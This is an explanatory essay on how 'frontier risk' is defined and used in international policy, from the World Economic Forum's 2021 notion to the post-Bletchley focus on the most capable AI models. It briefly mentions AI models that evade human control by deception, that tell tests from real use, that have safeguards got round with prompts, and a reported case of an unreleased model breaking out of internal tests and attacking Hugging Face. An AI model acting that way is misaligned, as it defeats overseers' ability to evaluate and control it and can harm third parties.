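# Frontier risk as a category in international policy: what it means and how it is applied

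## The bodies that use the term and what a risk category does

The term "frontier risk" has two meanings in international policy. Around 2021, experts convened by the World Economic Forum used it for any possible shock that few people understand, from a burst of methane from thawing permafrost to the militarisation of space. Since November 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI (artificial intelligence) Safety Summit, officials have mostly used it for harm from the most capable AI models of the day.

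The two meanings overlap in places. The chapter that set out the older one, the World Economic Forum's *Preparing for frontier risks in the new economy* (2021), includes AI weaponry and AI superintelligence among its examples. Its test, as summarised in *What are frontier risks and how can we prepare for them?* (Parrado and Woods, 2021), is whether the event's likelihood, its severity or both are unknown. The governments at Bletchley tied the term to the technology instead, in a statement quoted in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026): "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". A well-documented danger from a leading model fits the Bletchley wording but might fail the Forum's test, and permafrost falls outside the Bletchley wording entirely. The meaning of the phrase in a policy paper therefore depends on who wrote the paper.

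### Who uses the term, and with what authority

Very little of what these bodies write is legally binding. The clear exception is the European Union (EU)'s AI Act. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing, that the EU delayed the act's duties for "high-risk" systems by 16 months, while its transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. The UN Security Council could in principle bind states, since the UN Charter obliges members to carry out its decisions. The photograph with Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) shows António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, addressing the Council on AI as a threat to international peace and security, but a speech to the Council doesn't bind anyone.

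The AI summits produce declarations. Governments have met at Bletchley Park, in Seoul (May 2024), in Paris (February 2025) and in India (2026), with two further meetings in November 2026, one in Paris and one in Bridgetown, Barbados. The French presidency published the November Paris text as a press release, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published it as a diplomatic statement, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Both versions open with the same sentence, and neither government labels the text a treaty. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that also signed, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, who also reports a complaint from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the text is too weak. If the account in *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit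 in Barbados*, on the aggregator site Head Topics, is right, the organisers of the Bridgetown meeting planned pledges and calls to action but no negotiated outcome.

The UN separates its scientific work on AI from its AI diplomacy. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews evidence, and the co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies. According to Tanner and colleagues, they declined because recommendations would politicise the evidence. States discuss AI in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, object that scientists and diplomats have no structured way to talk to one another. They want a formal channel between the panel and the Dialogue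 before the next session, in New York in May 2027, and a common safety baseline built on existing texts. These texts include the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly high-income states. The principles are a political commitment and are not legally binding.

National AI institutes have their own network for technical work. In its founding statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out plans for four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. A year later the members dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the change as a new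 focus on the science of evaluation. The network's first finished product is advice to outside testers on matters such as choosing benchmarks and keeping logs, set out in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Two expert reports matter for the newer meaning. Governments at Bletchley commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, but its writers had full discretion over the content and make no policy recommendations. Its printed list of those who nominated advisers includes China but not the United States. The other report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), comes from the World Internet Conference, an organisation in Beijing. By the conference's own account, its founders registered it under Chinese law (World Internet Conference, 2022). They include Alibaba, Tencent, two Chinese internet agencies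 and the GSMA, the trade body of mobile operators. The report carries a notice that it does not represent the position of any individual, institution or country.

The same people work with several of these bodies. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge reviewed the first report informally and co-led the Chinese-hosted one, and Malcolm Murray of the French group SaferAI worked on both. Agreement between the reports is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if they had no contributors in common.

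Frontier risk in the older sense no longer has a dedicated institution. The World Economic Forum's *The Network of Global Future Councils* lists 35 expert councils for 2025–2026, including one on artificial general intelligence but none named for frontier risks. The Forum now keeps the 2021 frontier-risk articles on a page headed *Global Future Council on the Future of Complex Risks*.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it produces | Binding? |
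|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum and its councils | About 700 invited experts from business, government, universities and civil society, by the World Economic Forum's count | Reports and articles | No |
| AI summits since 2023 | Governments, with companies and researchers as guests | Declarations and pledges | No |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent members with a veto | Resolutions and statements | Its decisions bind UN members |
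| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all five UN regions, according to Tanner and colleagues | Annual evidence report, shorter briefs | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members, with companies and civil society; Finlay counts 170 countries taking part | Debate and a co-chairs' summary | No |
| OECD | Mostly high-income states | AI Principles, a scheme for classifying incidents | No |
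| European Union | 27 member states and the EU institutions | Laws, including the AI Act | Yes |
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU, on AISI's list; China is not a member | Testing guidance | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Over 100 experts; over 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers, as Bengio and colleagues explain | Review of the evidence | No |
| World Internet Conference | 190 organisations, firms and individuals from about 40 countries, by the count of the World Internet Conference (2024) | Reports and the yearly Wuzhen Summit | No |

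Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026) reports that the Wuzhen Summit of November 2026 drew about 1,800 delegates from 138 countries and regions. Attending the summit does not make a delegate a member or mean that the delegate endorses what the conference's committees publish.

### Hazard, likelihood, severity and reversibility

A full water pipe in an unheated attic that freezes is a hazard, meaning something that can do harm. Likelihood is the chance that the pipe bursts in a given winter, say one in fifty. Severity is the damage if it does, say €10,000. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of €200 a winter. A dripping tap that wastes €200 of water every winter has the same expected loss, but a sensible owner would replace the tap's washer and both insulate and insure the pipe.

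Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the damage. A loss can be irreversible even if what was lost had little monetary value. If a pipe leaks in an attic, a plasterer can restore the ceiling below, but family photographs ruined on the attic floor are gone for good if there were no other copies.

Policy bodies sort events in much the same way. The World Economic Forum's chapter puts minor road accidents at high likelihood and low impact, the attacks of 11 September 2001 at low likelihood and high impact, and the financial crisis of 2008 high on both. This is harder when one of the numbers is missing. If the pipe is made of a new plastic that nobody has tested through a winter, the owner has no likelihood to multiply by, and the €200 figure is a guess. The Forum's council suggested that decision-makers in this position set priorities by other criteria, such as the size of the possible impact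 or the time a risk takes to develop, and its sample ranking puts risks of high impact and unknown likelihood in the top tier.

When to respond to a harm depends partly on whether it can be reversed. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call for quick containment when harms are frequent and spread fast. When the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, they call for testing a system for dangerous capabilities before it is deployed and having a way to shut it down or roll it back.

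### The AI terms

An AI model is a mathematical structure that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which developers adjust by running the model on examples until its outputs improve. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, whereas an older system might only have recognised number plates. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

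An AI agent is a model-based system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human intervention, using tools such as a web browser. Because what an agent can do depends partly on its tools and permissions, Singapore's AI safety institute has written advice on testing whole systems as well as the models inside them.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. Researchers and poorer institutions benefit greatly from this, but the developer cannot recall a model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

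Training computation is the total number of arithmetic steps a developer's computers perform to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Readers can easily confuse this total with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. The word "compute" can mean the total, the speed or the hardware.

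A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including abilities its developer does not want it to have, such as finding ways to break into software. The results are imperfect evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that a model's test performance before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be afterwards, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

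### What a category does

Calling something a frontier risk affects what officials discuss. Global Issues reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, against three in 2017. Officials cannot tell from that count which concerns deserve a meeting, so the categories used to sort them matter. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their report to "emerging risks", those at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left broader concerns to other assessments, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly call military AI important but do not examine it.

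Participants also want different headings for the discussion. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's Global Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and that most other groups put safety first. Opening a meeting under the title "safety" therefore favours the priority of some groups from the start.

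A category can also determine who has duties once a government writes it into a rule. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 creates a classified process by which officials designate "covered frontier models". Under the order's voluntary framework, developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, so the label identifies the models covered without requiring any company to take part. California went further in its law SB 53, which includes public incident reporting provisions that cover four categories of risk. These provisions draw partly on the non-binding *International AI Safety Report*.

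Something similar may have happened in China. Participants at a Brookings discussion in July 2026 said that the three headings of the international reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law and drive work there on tracking risks. The remark is anonymous under the meeting's rules, and the summary names no statute, so the claim still needs to be verified. If it is right, the headings chosen for an advisory report deserve more attention than the report's legal status would suggest.

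The label also affects funding and testing, partly because it implies which office should take charge. The American order treats frontier models largely as a security matter. It gives the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, and only a consultative role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Yet NIST's AI centre has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the new access arrangement would contribute to those evaluations or run in parallel with them.

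The World Economic Forum's council advised governments to name an agency responsible for each frontier risk where they could, because such risks rarely fall within one department and officials otherwise tend to do nothing. Testers face the same allocation problem on a smaller scale. France's evaluation institute advises testers who are short of time, computing power or staff to identify, before running a test, whose decision it will inform and which results would change that decision.

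## Frontier risk as any little-understood shock

The World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Frontier Risks had 30 members when it published its definition in June 2021. Eric Parrado of the Inter-American Development Bank and Ngaire Woods of Oxford chaired the council. The members included a historian, a professor of global health, insurance executives and Michele Wucker, whose book *The Gray Rhino* was the source of the council's term for a large, likely threat that can be seen well in advance.

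The council looked for frontier risks in areas where people are going beyond what they know. In its chapter for the World Economic Forum, it named four: new territory (such as outer space), ecological limits, new forms of communication, and technologies that alter human beings. The definition requires little more than that a risk's likelihood or impact be unknown. The risk may be an extreme version of a known one or entirely new. It may emerge quickly, gradually or non-linearly, as when little happens for years and then a small further change has a very large effect.

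The council showed the boundary on a grid with three levels of likelihood (low, high, unknown) and the same three levels of impact. Frontier risks occupy the five of nine cells in which at least one value is unknown. An isolated data theft counts as a frontier risk because its likelihood is unknown, even though the council rated its impact as low. A supervolcanic eruption falls outside the category because the council gave it a low likelihood and a high impact.

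The Forum didn't use this definition consistently. Its January 2021 press release, *The World Needs to Wake Up to Long-Term Risks*, described frontier risks as "high-impact, low-probability" events, which would include the supervolcano but exclude the data theft. The grid is closer to the definition than the press release is, because an unknown probability differs from a low one.

### Why the council wanted separate attention

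The council gave three reasons for treating frontier risks separately from other risks. Their early signs are faint, few people outside a small group of experts understand them, and they could strike at any time and with any force. Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker with a seat on the council, described the last reason slightly differently, as great uncertainty over whether and how the risks will appear.

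Whiteman (2021), a council member, discusses the faint signs most fully in *Making sense of frontier risks and identifying early warning signs*. She draws on research into "sensemaking", or how people turn scattered observations into a story they can act on. People tend to give an observation no meaning until they have a plausible story for it, and they can't build that story from observations they never noticed. They also rely on past experience and pay less attention to what is far away. For example, past successes in space could lead decision-makers to overlook growing debris in orbit.

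Whiteman's proposed remedies include a public dashboard of slow trends, modelled on Johns Hopkins University's COVID-19 dashboard. The comparison is a little generous, because the Johns Hopkins team counted cases of a disease that everybody was already watching, while the builders of a frontier-risk dashboard would first have to decide which faint signals to count. Her other example is more modest and probably easier to copy. Swissgrid, the Swiss electricity network operator, gives all its employees an app for reporting anything that might threaten safety or operations.

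The council also listed eleven "pathologies" that keep decision-makers from preparing. Some are mental habits, such as discounting the future or assuming that somebody else will deal with the problem. Others come from institutions. Election cycles reward spending on immediate priorities, responsibility is divided among so many people that nobody decides, and experts work apart from the people who set policy. Officials may also avoid acknowledging a risk because doing so brings legal or financial obligations.

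This is a sensible list, but the council did not measure any of the causes or say which matter most, and it conceded that each could fill a field of study. The causes are also not unique to frontier risks. Parrado and Woods blame several of them for the poor response to COVID-19, which they do not regard as a frontier risk. They argue that vague warnings and missing information make the same weaknesses worse. The case for a separate category therefore depends more on the three reasons than on the pathologies.

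### The nine shocks of 2021

Five months before the definition appeared, the council contributed a postscript to the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2021* (2021). The editors wanted a list of potential shocks that were less well known than pandemics or debt crises but would have huge impacts. They offered the list to prompt wider thinking and did not claim it was complete. A note attributes the views to the council alone.

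| Shock | What the council imagined |
|---|---|
| Accidental war | Governments lacking accurate information let a skirmish between states escalate |
| Anarchic uprising | Young activists mobilise against elites, while others use AI-powered social media to spread disinformation |
| Brain-machine interface exploited | Companies, governments or individuals extract data from people's minds for profit or repression |
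| Collapse of an established democracy | A government hollows out the law step by step and turns authoritarian |
| Geomagnetic disruption | The Earth's magnetic poles reverse rapidly |
| Gene editing for human enhancement | Secret state programmes produce people suited to space, the Arctic or the deep sea |
| Neurochemical control | States or others use drugs to control adversaries or crowds |
| Permafrost melt releases ancient microorganisms | A virus unknown to modern science escapes from thawing ground |
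| Deployment of small-scale nuclear weapons | Low-yield warheads spread, blur deterrence and lead to nuclear war |

None of the nine risks comes from AI itself. AI appears once, in the uprising, as a tool for spreading disinformation. It features more in the council's June grid, where two of the ten frontier examples are AI risks. The council's membership may partly explain why AI features so little among the nine. Judging by the job titles in the chapter, only one of the 30 members, Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, was a professor of computer engineering. But the editors had asked for a sample, so the list is poor evidence that the council thought AI was safe.

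### A pandemic, an AI weapon and a financial crisis

The council's members placed pandemics outside the category altogether, although many readers would expect a pandemic to have been a frontier risk before 2020 and an ordinary one afterwards. Parrado and Woods call pandemics grey rhinos, and Fields, in *Horizon scanning for new risks*, quotes Saadia Zahidi, a managing director at the Forum, as saying that its annual report had highlighted the danger since 2006. Both remarks date from after the outbreak and may reflect some hindsight, but anybody can check the earlier reports.

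Attention to infectious diseases rose in 2020. According to the World Economic Forum (2021), they moved from tenth place to first in its ranking of risks by impact. In the 2026 ranking, they fell to 27th over two years and 22nd over ten. The survey questions changed in between, so the ranks aren't strictly comparable. But scientists certainly did not know less about pandemics in 2026 than in 2021, so a risk's rank does not show how well it is understood.

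The council did classify some pandemics as frontier risks. The grid includes a human-engineered pandemic, with high impact and unknown likelihood, and the list of nine includes the ancient virus in the permafrost. The classification depends on the pathogen's origin, because experts can draw on a long record of natural outbreaks but have no comparable record of engineered ones.

An AI-controlled weapon passes the test, but the council described its likelihood in two ways. Its grid gave AI weaponry a high likelihood and an unknown impact, while the accompanying text said the likelihood of "unforeseen damage from AI weaponry" is unknown. Both can be true if armies are likely to field such weapons but nobody can estimate how often the weapons will fail or what the failures will do. In that case, the deployment is foreseeable and only the unplanned damage is a frontier risk. The council's reason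 about scarce expertise was also weakening at the time. In June 2021 one of its members, Jake Okechukwu Effoduh, published an article on the World Economic Forum's website calling for regulation of AI-powered weapons. Public debate of that kind makes a risk familiar well before anyone can quantify it.

A familiar kind of financial crisis does not meet the definition of a frontier risk. The 2008 crisis, which the council rated high on both scales, followed a series of warning signs, and the 2021 report already included asset bubbles and debt crises in its regular list of global risks. However, the definition also covers extreme versions of known risks, so a crisis that spread through a new financial instrument, with losses that no regulator could estimate beforehand, could qualify.

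A risk therefore leaves the category once researchers can give usable estimates of both its likelihood and its impact, because neither is then unknown. The council never wrote this down as a rule, but its treatment of climate change is an example. It stated that climate change is not a frontier risk and put warming of 3°C in the same cell as the 2008 crisis, but it still classed a sudden release of methane from permafrost as a frontier risk.

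A risk can therefore leave the category without becoming less dangerous. Warming of 3°C is excluded and an isolated data theft is included, although the theft is not the worse of the two. A government office set up to watch frontier risks would have to hand each one to another department as soon as its research succeeded, and that department would have to be ready to take it on.

The council also left open whose understanding counts. Its definition depends on whether the likelihood or impact is known at all, but one of its reasons for concern is that knowledge stays within a small group. If a few specialists have a sound estimate that no minister has heard of, the risk no longer meets the definition, even though it still has the problem that made the council want separate attention for such risks.

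### From frontier risks to complex risks

The Forum still credited the frontier council in the *Global Risks Report 2022* (2022), so the council on complex risks replaced it later. Woods stayed on as co-chair, alongside Azeem Azhar, who runs the research firm Exponential View.

According to the World Economic Forum, the new council instead studies clusters of risks that arise where AI acceleration, climate change, rivalry between states and demographic change meet. It uses the term "polycrisis" for several crises that together cause more trouble than they would separately. Each crisis may be well understood, but people struggle to foresee the combination. Pandemics and debt, which the frontier council had set aside as grey rhinos, are therefore back in scope.

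The World Economic Forum's definitions still contain some of the older idea. Its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) describes technological acceleration as a force that can "rapidly give rise to novel and unpredictable global risks", but specifies that such a force is not itself a risk.

### The Global Risks Perception Survey

The World Economic Forum bases its yearly ranking on its Global Risks Perception Survey, which it sends to people in its own network. For the 2026 edition, it received 1,564 responses between 12 August and 22 September 2025. According to its notes on method, it kept 1,302 after discarding duplicates and any completed in under two minutes.

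Respondents assess 33 risks chosen in advance by the Forum. They first pick the one they think most likely to cause a material global crisis in 2026, and the Forum counts the picks. They then score the severity of each risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten, and the Forum ranks the risks by their average scores. Only 1,105 people scored at least one risk. Respondents can nominate a missing risk, but the Forum does not include it in the ranking.

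The World Economic Forum lists "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" separately from "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies", which it discusses mainly in connection with quantum technology. Its meaning of "frontier" differs from both the council's and the one in "frontier AI". The Forum's figures show that the frontier item would mislead a reader who wanted to know how worried its experts are about advanced AI.

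| Item | Crisis in 2026: share of picks and rank | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 4%, 8th | 30th | 5th |
| Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | Under 1%, 30th | 33rd (last) | 25th |

AI's 8th place for 2026 reflects the choices of only about 50 people, or 4% of the 1,302 respondents, so it doesn't show broad concern. In the two-year column, AI falls to 30th. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see AI's harms as still distant, or as part of other items such as armed conflict and disinformation. The first of these explanations fits poorly with 8th place for 2026. A simpler explanation is that the columns come from different questions. In one, respondents pick the likeliest crisis, and in the other they score the severity of each risk. Suppose that 5 people in 100 pick AI as the likeliest crisis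 and score it 7, while the other 95 score it 3. AI then gets 5% of the picks but an average severity of only 3.2, which ranks it below any risk that everybody scores at 4.

Comparisons between years need similar care, because the list of risks changes. *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) notes that the 2022 survey had a single item for adverse technological advances, which ranked 8th over a ten-year horizon. AI's 5th place is for a narrower item. The *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) notes that the Forum also added "online harms" in 2024. Any new item may draw concern away from related ones.

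The results also depend on who answers. Business supplied 38% of the 2026 respondents and government 10%, and the World Economic Forum weights everyone equally. The Forum also surveys more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies about threats to their own country over the next two years. In that survey, adverse outcomes of AI ranked first in Viet Nam and fourth in the United States. By comparison, the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) records 143,459 interviews in 2025. A larger sample would measure public opinion better, but it would not make respondents better at judging an unfamiliar technology.

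The perception survey is decent evidence of what a well-connected group of people worries about and how those worries change with the time horizon. It doesn't measure the probability of any risk, and the Forum states that the report offers no predictions. The report for 2020, the year of the pandemic, ranked infectious diseases tenth by impact. The survey is particularly poorly suited to frontier risks in the council's sense. Few respondents will have heard of such a risk, it may not be among the 33 listed, and respondents can't record an unknown impact on a scale from 1 to 7.

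## Frontier AI risk as harm from the most capable models

Before 2023 "frontier AI" was an uncommon phrase with no settled meaning. For a blog post that October, Nerlich (2023) searched for it in Scopus, a database of academic articles, and got nine results. The oldest, from 2019, used the phrase for new medical applications of AI. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic then adopted it, as did the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. In November 2023 the British government made frontier AI the focus of the Bletchley summit.

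### The definitions of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, gave the phrase a detailed policy meaning. It defined frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models that could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to put public safety at severe risk. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can then adapt them to many tasks. The risks are significant physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, whether through accident or deliberate misuse. The paper's examples are a model that lets a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons, one that produces highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each recipient, one with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks, and one that evades human control by deception.

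The word "could" matters because Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules that apply before anybody knows whether a model is dangerous. They judged that the models in use in mid-2023 did not yet appear to have dangerous capabilities, so on a strict reading the category had no proven members at the time. They advised regulators to assume that the next generation might qualify, but they also conceded that the definition was too imprecise to use in regulation.

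The paper gives three reasons why rules for particular industries would not be enough. First, specific abilities can appear suddenly as developers scale up a model, even when its overall performance improves smoothly, although researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Second, safeguards on a released model can fail because users keep finding prompts that get round them. Third, a dangerous model can spread through open release, copying or theft to criminals and hostile governments that no regulator can reach.

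Unpredictability was also central to the World Economic Forum's older meaning, but the Forum's council used it to decide which risks counted as frontier risks, while Anderljung and colleagues treat it as a reason for concern. If researchers could estimate exactly how likely a leading model was to contribute to an attack, and how bad the attack would be, the danger would no longer fit the council's definition but would still fit the one used by Anderljung and colleagues.

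The British definition of frontier AI does not require a model to be dangerous. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the Bletchley meeting, describes frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many kinds of work and "match or exceed" the abilities of "today's most advanced models". A leading model that couldn't seriously harm anybody would be frontier AI under this definition but not under Anderljung's.

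The government reintroduced danger as a criterion when it chose the summit's topics. It illustrated the scope with a diagram of generality against capability, and explained that a small set of harms was most likely to arise at the frontier or, in a few cases, through very specific narrow AI systems, which perform one task or a small set of tasks. It then picked two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. Misuse meant people using new AI capabilities to carry out biological attacks or cyberattacks, develop dangerous technologies or interfere with critical systems. The government described loss of control much more vaguely, as risks that could emerge from advanced systems that people would want to align with their values and intentions.

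The UK government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to domestic policy and to other forums, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. The summit had room for only about 100 participants over two days, and the government did not want to duplicate existing work. But it acknowledged that these risks come from AI "both at the frontier and not", so leaving them off the agenda did not imply that frontier models cannot cause them. Oliver Marsh, in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, objected that the UK did not need to devote all its effort to frontier risks. His organisation, AlgorithmWatch, tracks harmful automated decisions, such as those about welfare payments and credit scores.

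The UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), sorts risks under three headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The societal harms are a decline in reliable information, labour market disruption and bias. On jobs, the paper cites studies that found IT, finance and law among the most exposed sectors, and it leaves open whether new roles will offset the losses. It puts deliberate disinformation campaigns under misuse and says market concentration among AI developers could aggravate other risks. The paper carries a notice that it does not represent government policy, so it didn't commit the summit to the three headings. A reference to "the UK's categories" from 2023 is therefore ambiguous unless it names the document.

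The text that governments endorsed at Bletchley is broader still. Digital Watch's *The Bletchley Declaration on AI safety*, which reproduces it in full, reports that 28 nations supported it. The declaration adds "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" to the British wording about general-purpose models. It names misuse and problems of control as sources of substantial risk, and also expresses particular concern about frontier systems that amplify disinformation. Outside its passage on the frontier, it calls fairness, privacy, bias and human rights "critically important". It does not mention mass job loss, and employment appears only in a list of areas of daily life where AI is already in use and poses risks.

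### The moving edge

Based on all these definitions of a frontier model and the harms that worried their authors, frontier AI risk has two requirements. The model must be among the most capable, and its capability must cause the harm or make it worse.

The most advanced models change over time, and the British phrase "today's most advanced models" doesn't make clear which date "today" refers to. If it means October 2023, every later model at least as capable as the best of that month is frontier AI, and the category grows each year. If it means the day someone applies the definition, older models drop out as better ones appear. The British government seems to have meant the second, because it announced work to identify where the frontier was and where it might advance.

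A model does not become safer when it is no longer at the frontier. If a model released in 2025 can help an untrained person grow a dangerous pathogen, its advice will be just as useful to an attacker after a better model overtakes it in 2026. The danger may even increase as the capability becomes cheaper to reproduce. The UK discussion paper cites research suggesting that better algorithms roughly halved the computation needed for a given level of performance each year. At that rate, developers could reproduce a capability after three years with about an eighth of the original computation, which many more of them could afford.

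Anderljung and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their definition depends on danger as well as rank. They suggest looking for candidates first among models that advance the state of the art. Once testers have found dangerous systems, regulators could also cover any training run likely to produce the same capabilities, even if the resulting model would not be among the leaders. This rule would keep old but dangerous models in the category and cover more developers every year, including small ones.

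Open-weight models follow the leaders as well. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) judged it almost certain that open-source models would go on improving behind the frontier. Estimates of how far behind depend heavily on what one counts. Anderljung and colleagues collected these examples:

| Original | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, a language model from Meta | Users posted the weights online against Meta's terms | About a week |
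| ChatGPT | Stanford researchers built an imitation, Alpaca, for under $600 | About three months |
| GPT-3 | DeepMind developed a stronger model, Gopher | About seven months |
| AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins | Researchers released a similarly capable open model, OpenFold | About two years |

Of the four examples in the table, only OpenFold is an open model that matched the original. The others are a leak, a low-cost imitation and a competitor's model, so an average of the four would mean very little. The paper also warns that the examples are not necessarily typical, and all of them predate the current generation of models.

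The lag matters because, until an open-weight equivalent appears, a company that offers a leading model only through its own service can monitor users and withdraw access. Defenders can use the interval to prepare, just as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the affected company has released a fix. This is probably the best argument for watching the frontier in particular, even though dangers persist behind it. Officials who test the leading models learn early what many more people will be able to do later.

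Officials get that notice only if they know about the leading models, and the most capable model on a given day may be one that no outsider has tested. *Frontier Panic* (Wakefield, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of the company's internal tests and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

### Specialised models, agents and robots

A model can be dangerous without being general-purpose. Anderljung and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told a narrow drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be at least as deadly. Somebody would still have to make the molecules, and the predictions might be wrong.

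The paper nonetheless excludes narrow models from frontier AI. It argues that anybody who builds a model to maximise toxicity or the virulence of a pathogen intends or at least foresees the harm, so targeted laws can deal with them and courts can establish liability more easily. This argument works well for a purpose-built weapon-design tool but is weaker for the drug-discovery system, which researchers turned to a dangerous task simply by giving it a different goal. The paper does include foundation models that somebody could adapt to do severe harm in one narrow field.

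British government documents differed on whether frontier AI includes powerful narrow systems. The discussion paper excluded systems such as AlphaFold because they cannot perform a wide enough variety of tasks. The introduction to the summit included some narrow systems, on the grounds that nobody could know how general the riskiest future systems would be and that a general model might use narrow ones as tools.

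Tools raise a separate difficulty because they change what a system can do without changing the model's weights. A developer turns a model into an agent by adding a program, called a scaffold, that prompts it for a plan and then for each step. Anderljung and colleagues compare the model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools she has. They cite a group that connected a language model to the internet, to software for running code and to a remote-controlled laboratory. The group reported that in some cases the model would plan and carry out viable methods of making illegal drugs and chemical weapons. Testing the same model in a plain chat window would have missed part of that danger.

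This gap in the definitions was fairly small in 2023, when the UK discussion paper found that agents struggled with most tasks and often got stuck in loops. It is larger now that agents can break into other organisations' computers.

In the World Internet Conference's November 2026 report, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define frontier AI as "AI models at the frontier of capability in general-purpose or specialized domains", together with the agents, groups of interacting agents and embodied systems built on them. Embodied systems act in the physical world through robots, vehicles or industrial equipment. The definition sets no threshold for a model's size or training computation, unlike the California and EU statutes that the Center for Data Innovation compares. They also write that the boundary moves with a system's tools, permissions and operating environment as well as with technical progress.

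| Definition | Is danger part of it? | Specialised models | Agents and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Yes | Excluded, unless adapted from a foundation model | Not named, though the paper discusses tools |
| UK government, October 2023 | No | Outside the definition, but some were within the summit's scope | Not named |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Only for narrow AI | Included if they could cause harm | Not named |
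| Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, November 2026 | Mentioned in the scope, absent from the glossary | Included | Included |

A bank might use an AI agent to draft payments for a clerk to approve. If the bank then lets the agent send payments itself, a mistake or a malicious instruction can move money, even though the developer has not changed the model. Under the 2026 definition, such a change could in principle bring a system into the category. The developer could not have ruled this out by testing the model before release, and the bank would bear some of the responsibility.

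The wider definition also covers harmless systems. Under the report's glossary, the leading system in any specialised field would count as frontier AI, including the strongest Go program. The report's longer statement of scope partly avoids this by adding that frontier systems may pose major risks that people cannot fully anticipate or constrain. A government that copied the definition into a rule would do well to include this qualification.

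### Harm that the capability causes or worsens

A harm is a frontier AI risk in this sense if it depends on what the most capable models can do. An attack on a hospital is more likely to qualify if a model found a flaw in the hospital's software that the attacker could not have found without it. The involvement of a company with a leading model is not enough. If a thief steals card numbers from that company's billing department, the result is an ordinary data breach. A city that wrongly refuses welfare payments because of a crude scoring formula does serious harm, but it could have done so with software from the 1990s.

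"Worsens" is harder to apply than "causes" because it requires comparing the harm with what would have happened otherwise. The UK discussion paper accepts that many harms to public information would not be new, but argues that frontier AI may accelerate existing trends. If accelerating a trend counts as worsening a harm, labour market disruption also qualifies, provided that more capable models displace more workers. Applying this condition alone would therefore not yield the summit's short list. Anderljung and colleagues narrow the category by requiring that the harm be severe, while the British government narrowed it by leaving some topics to other meetings.

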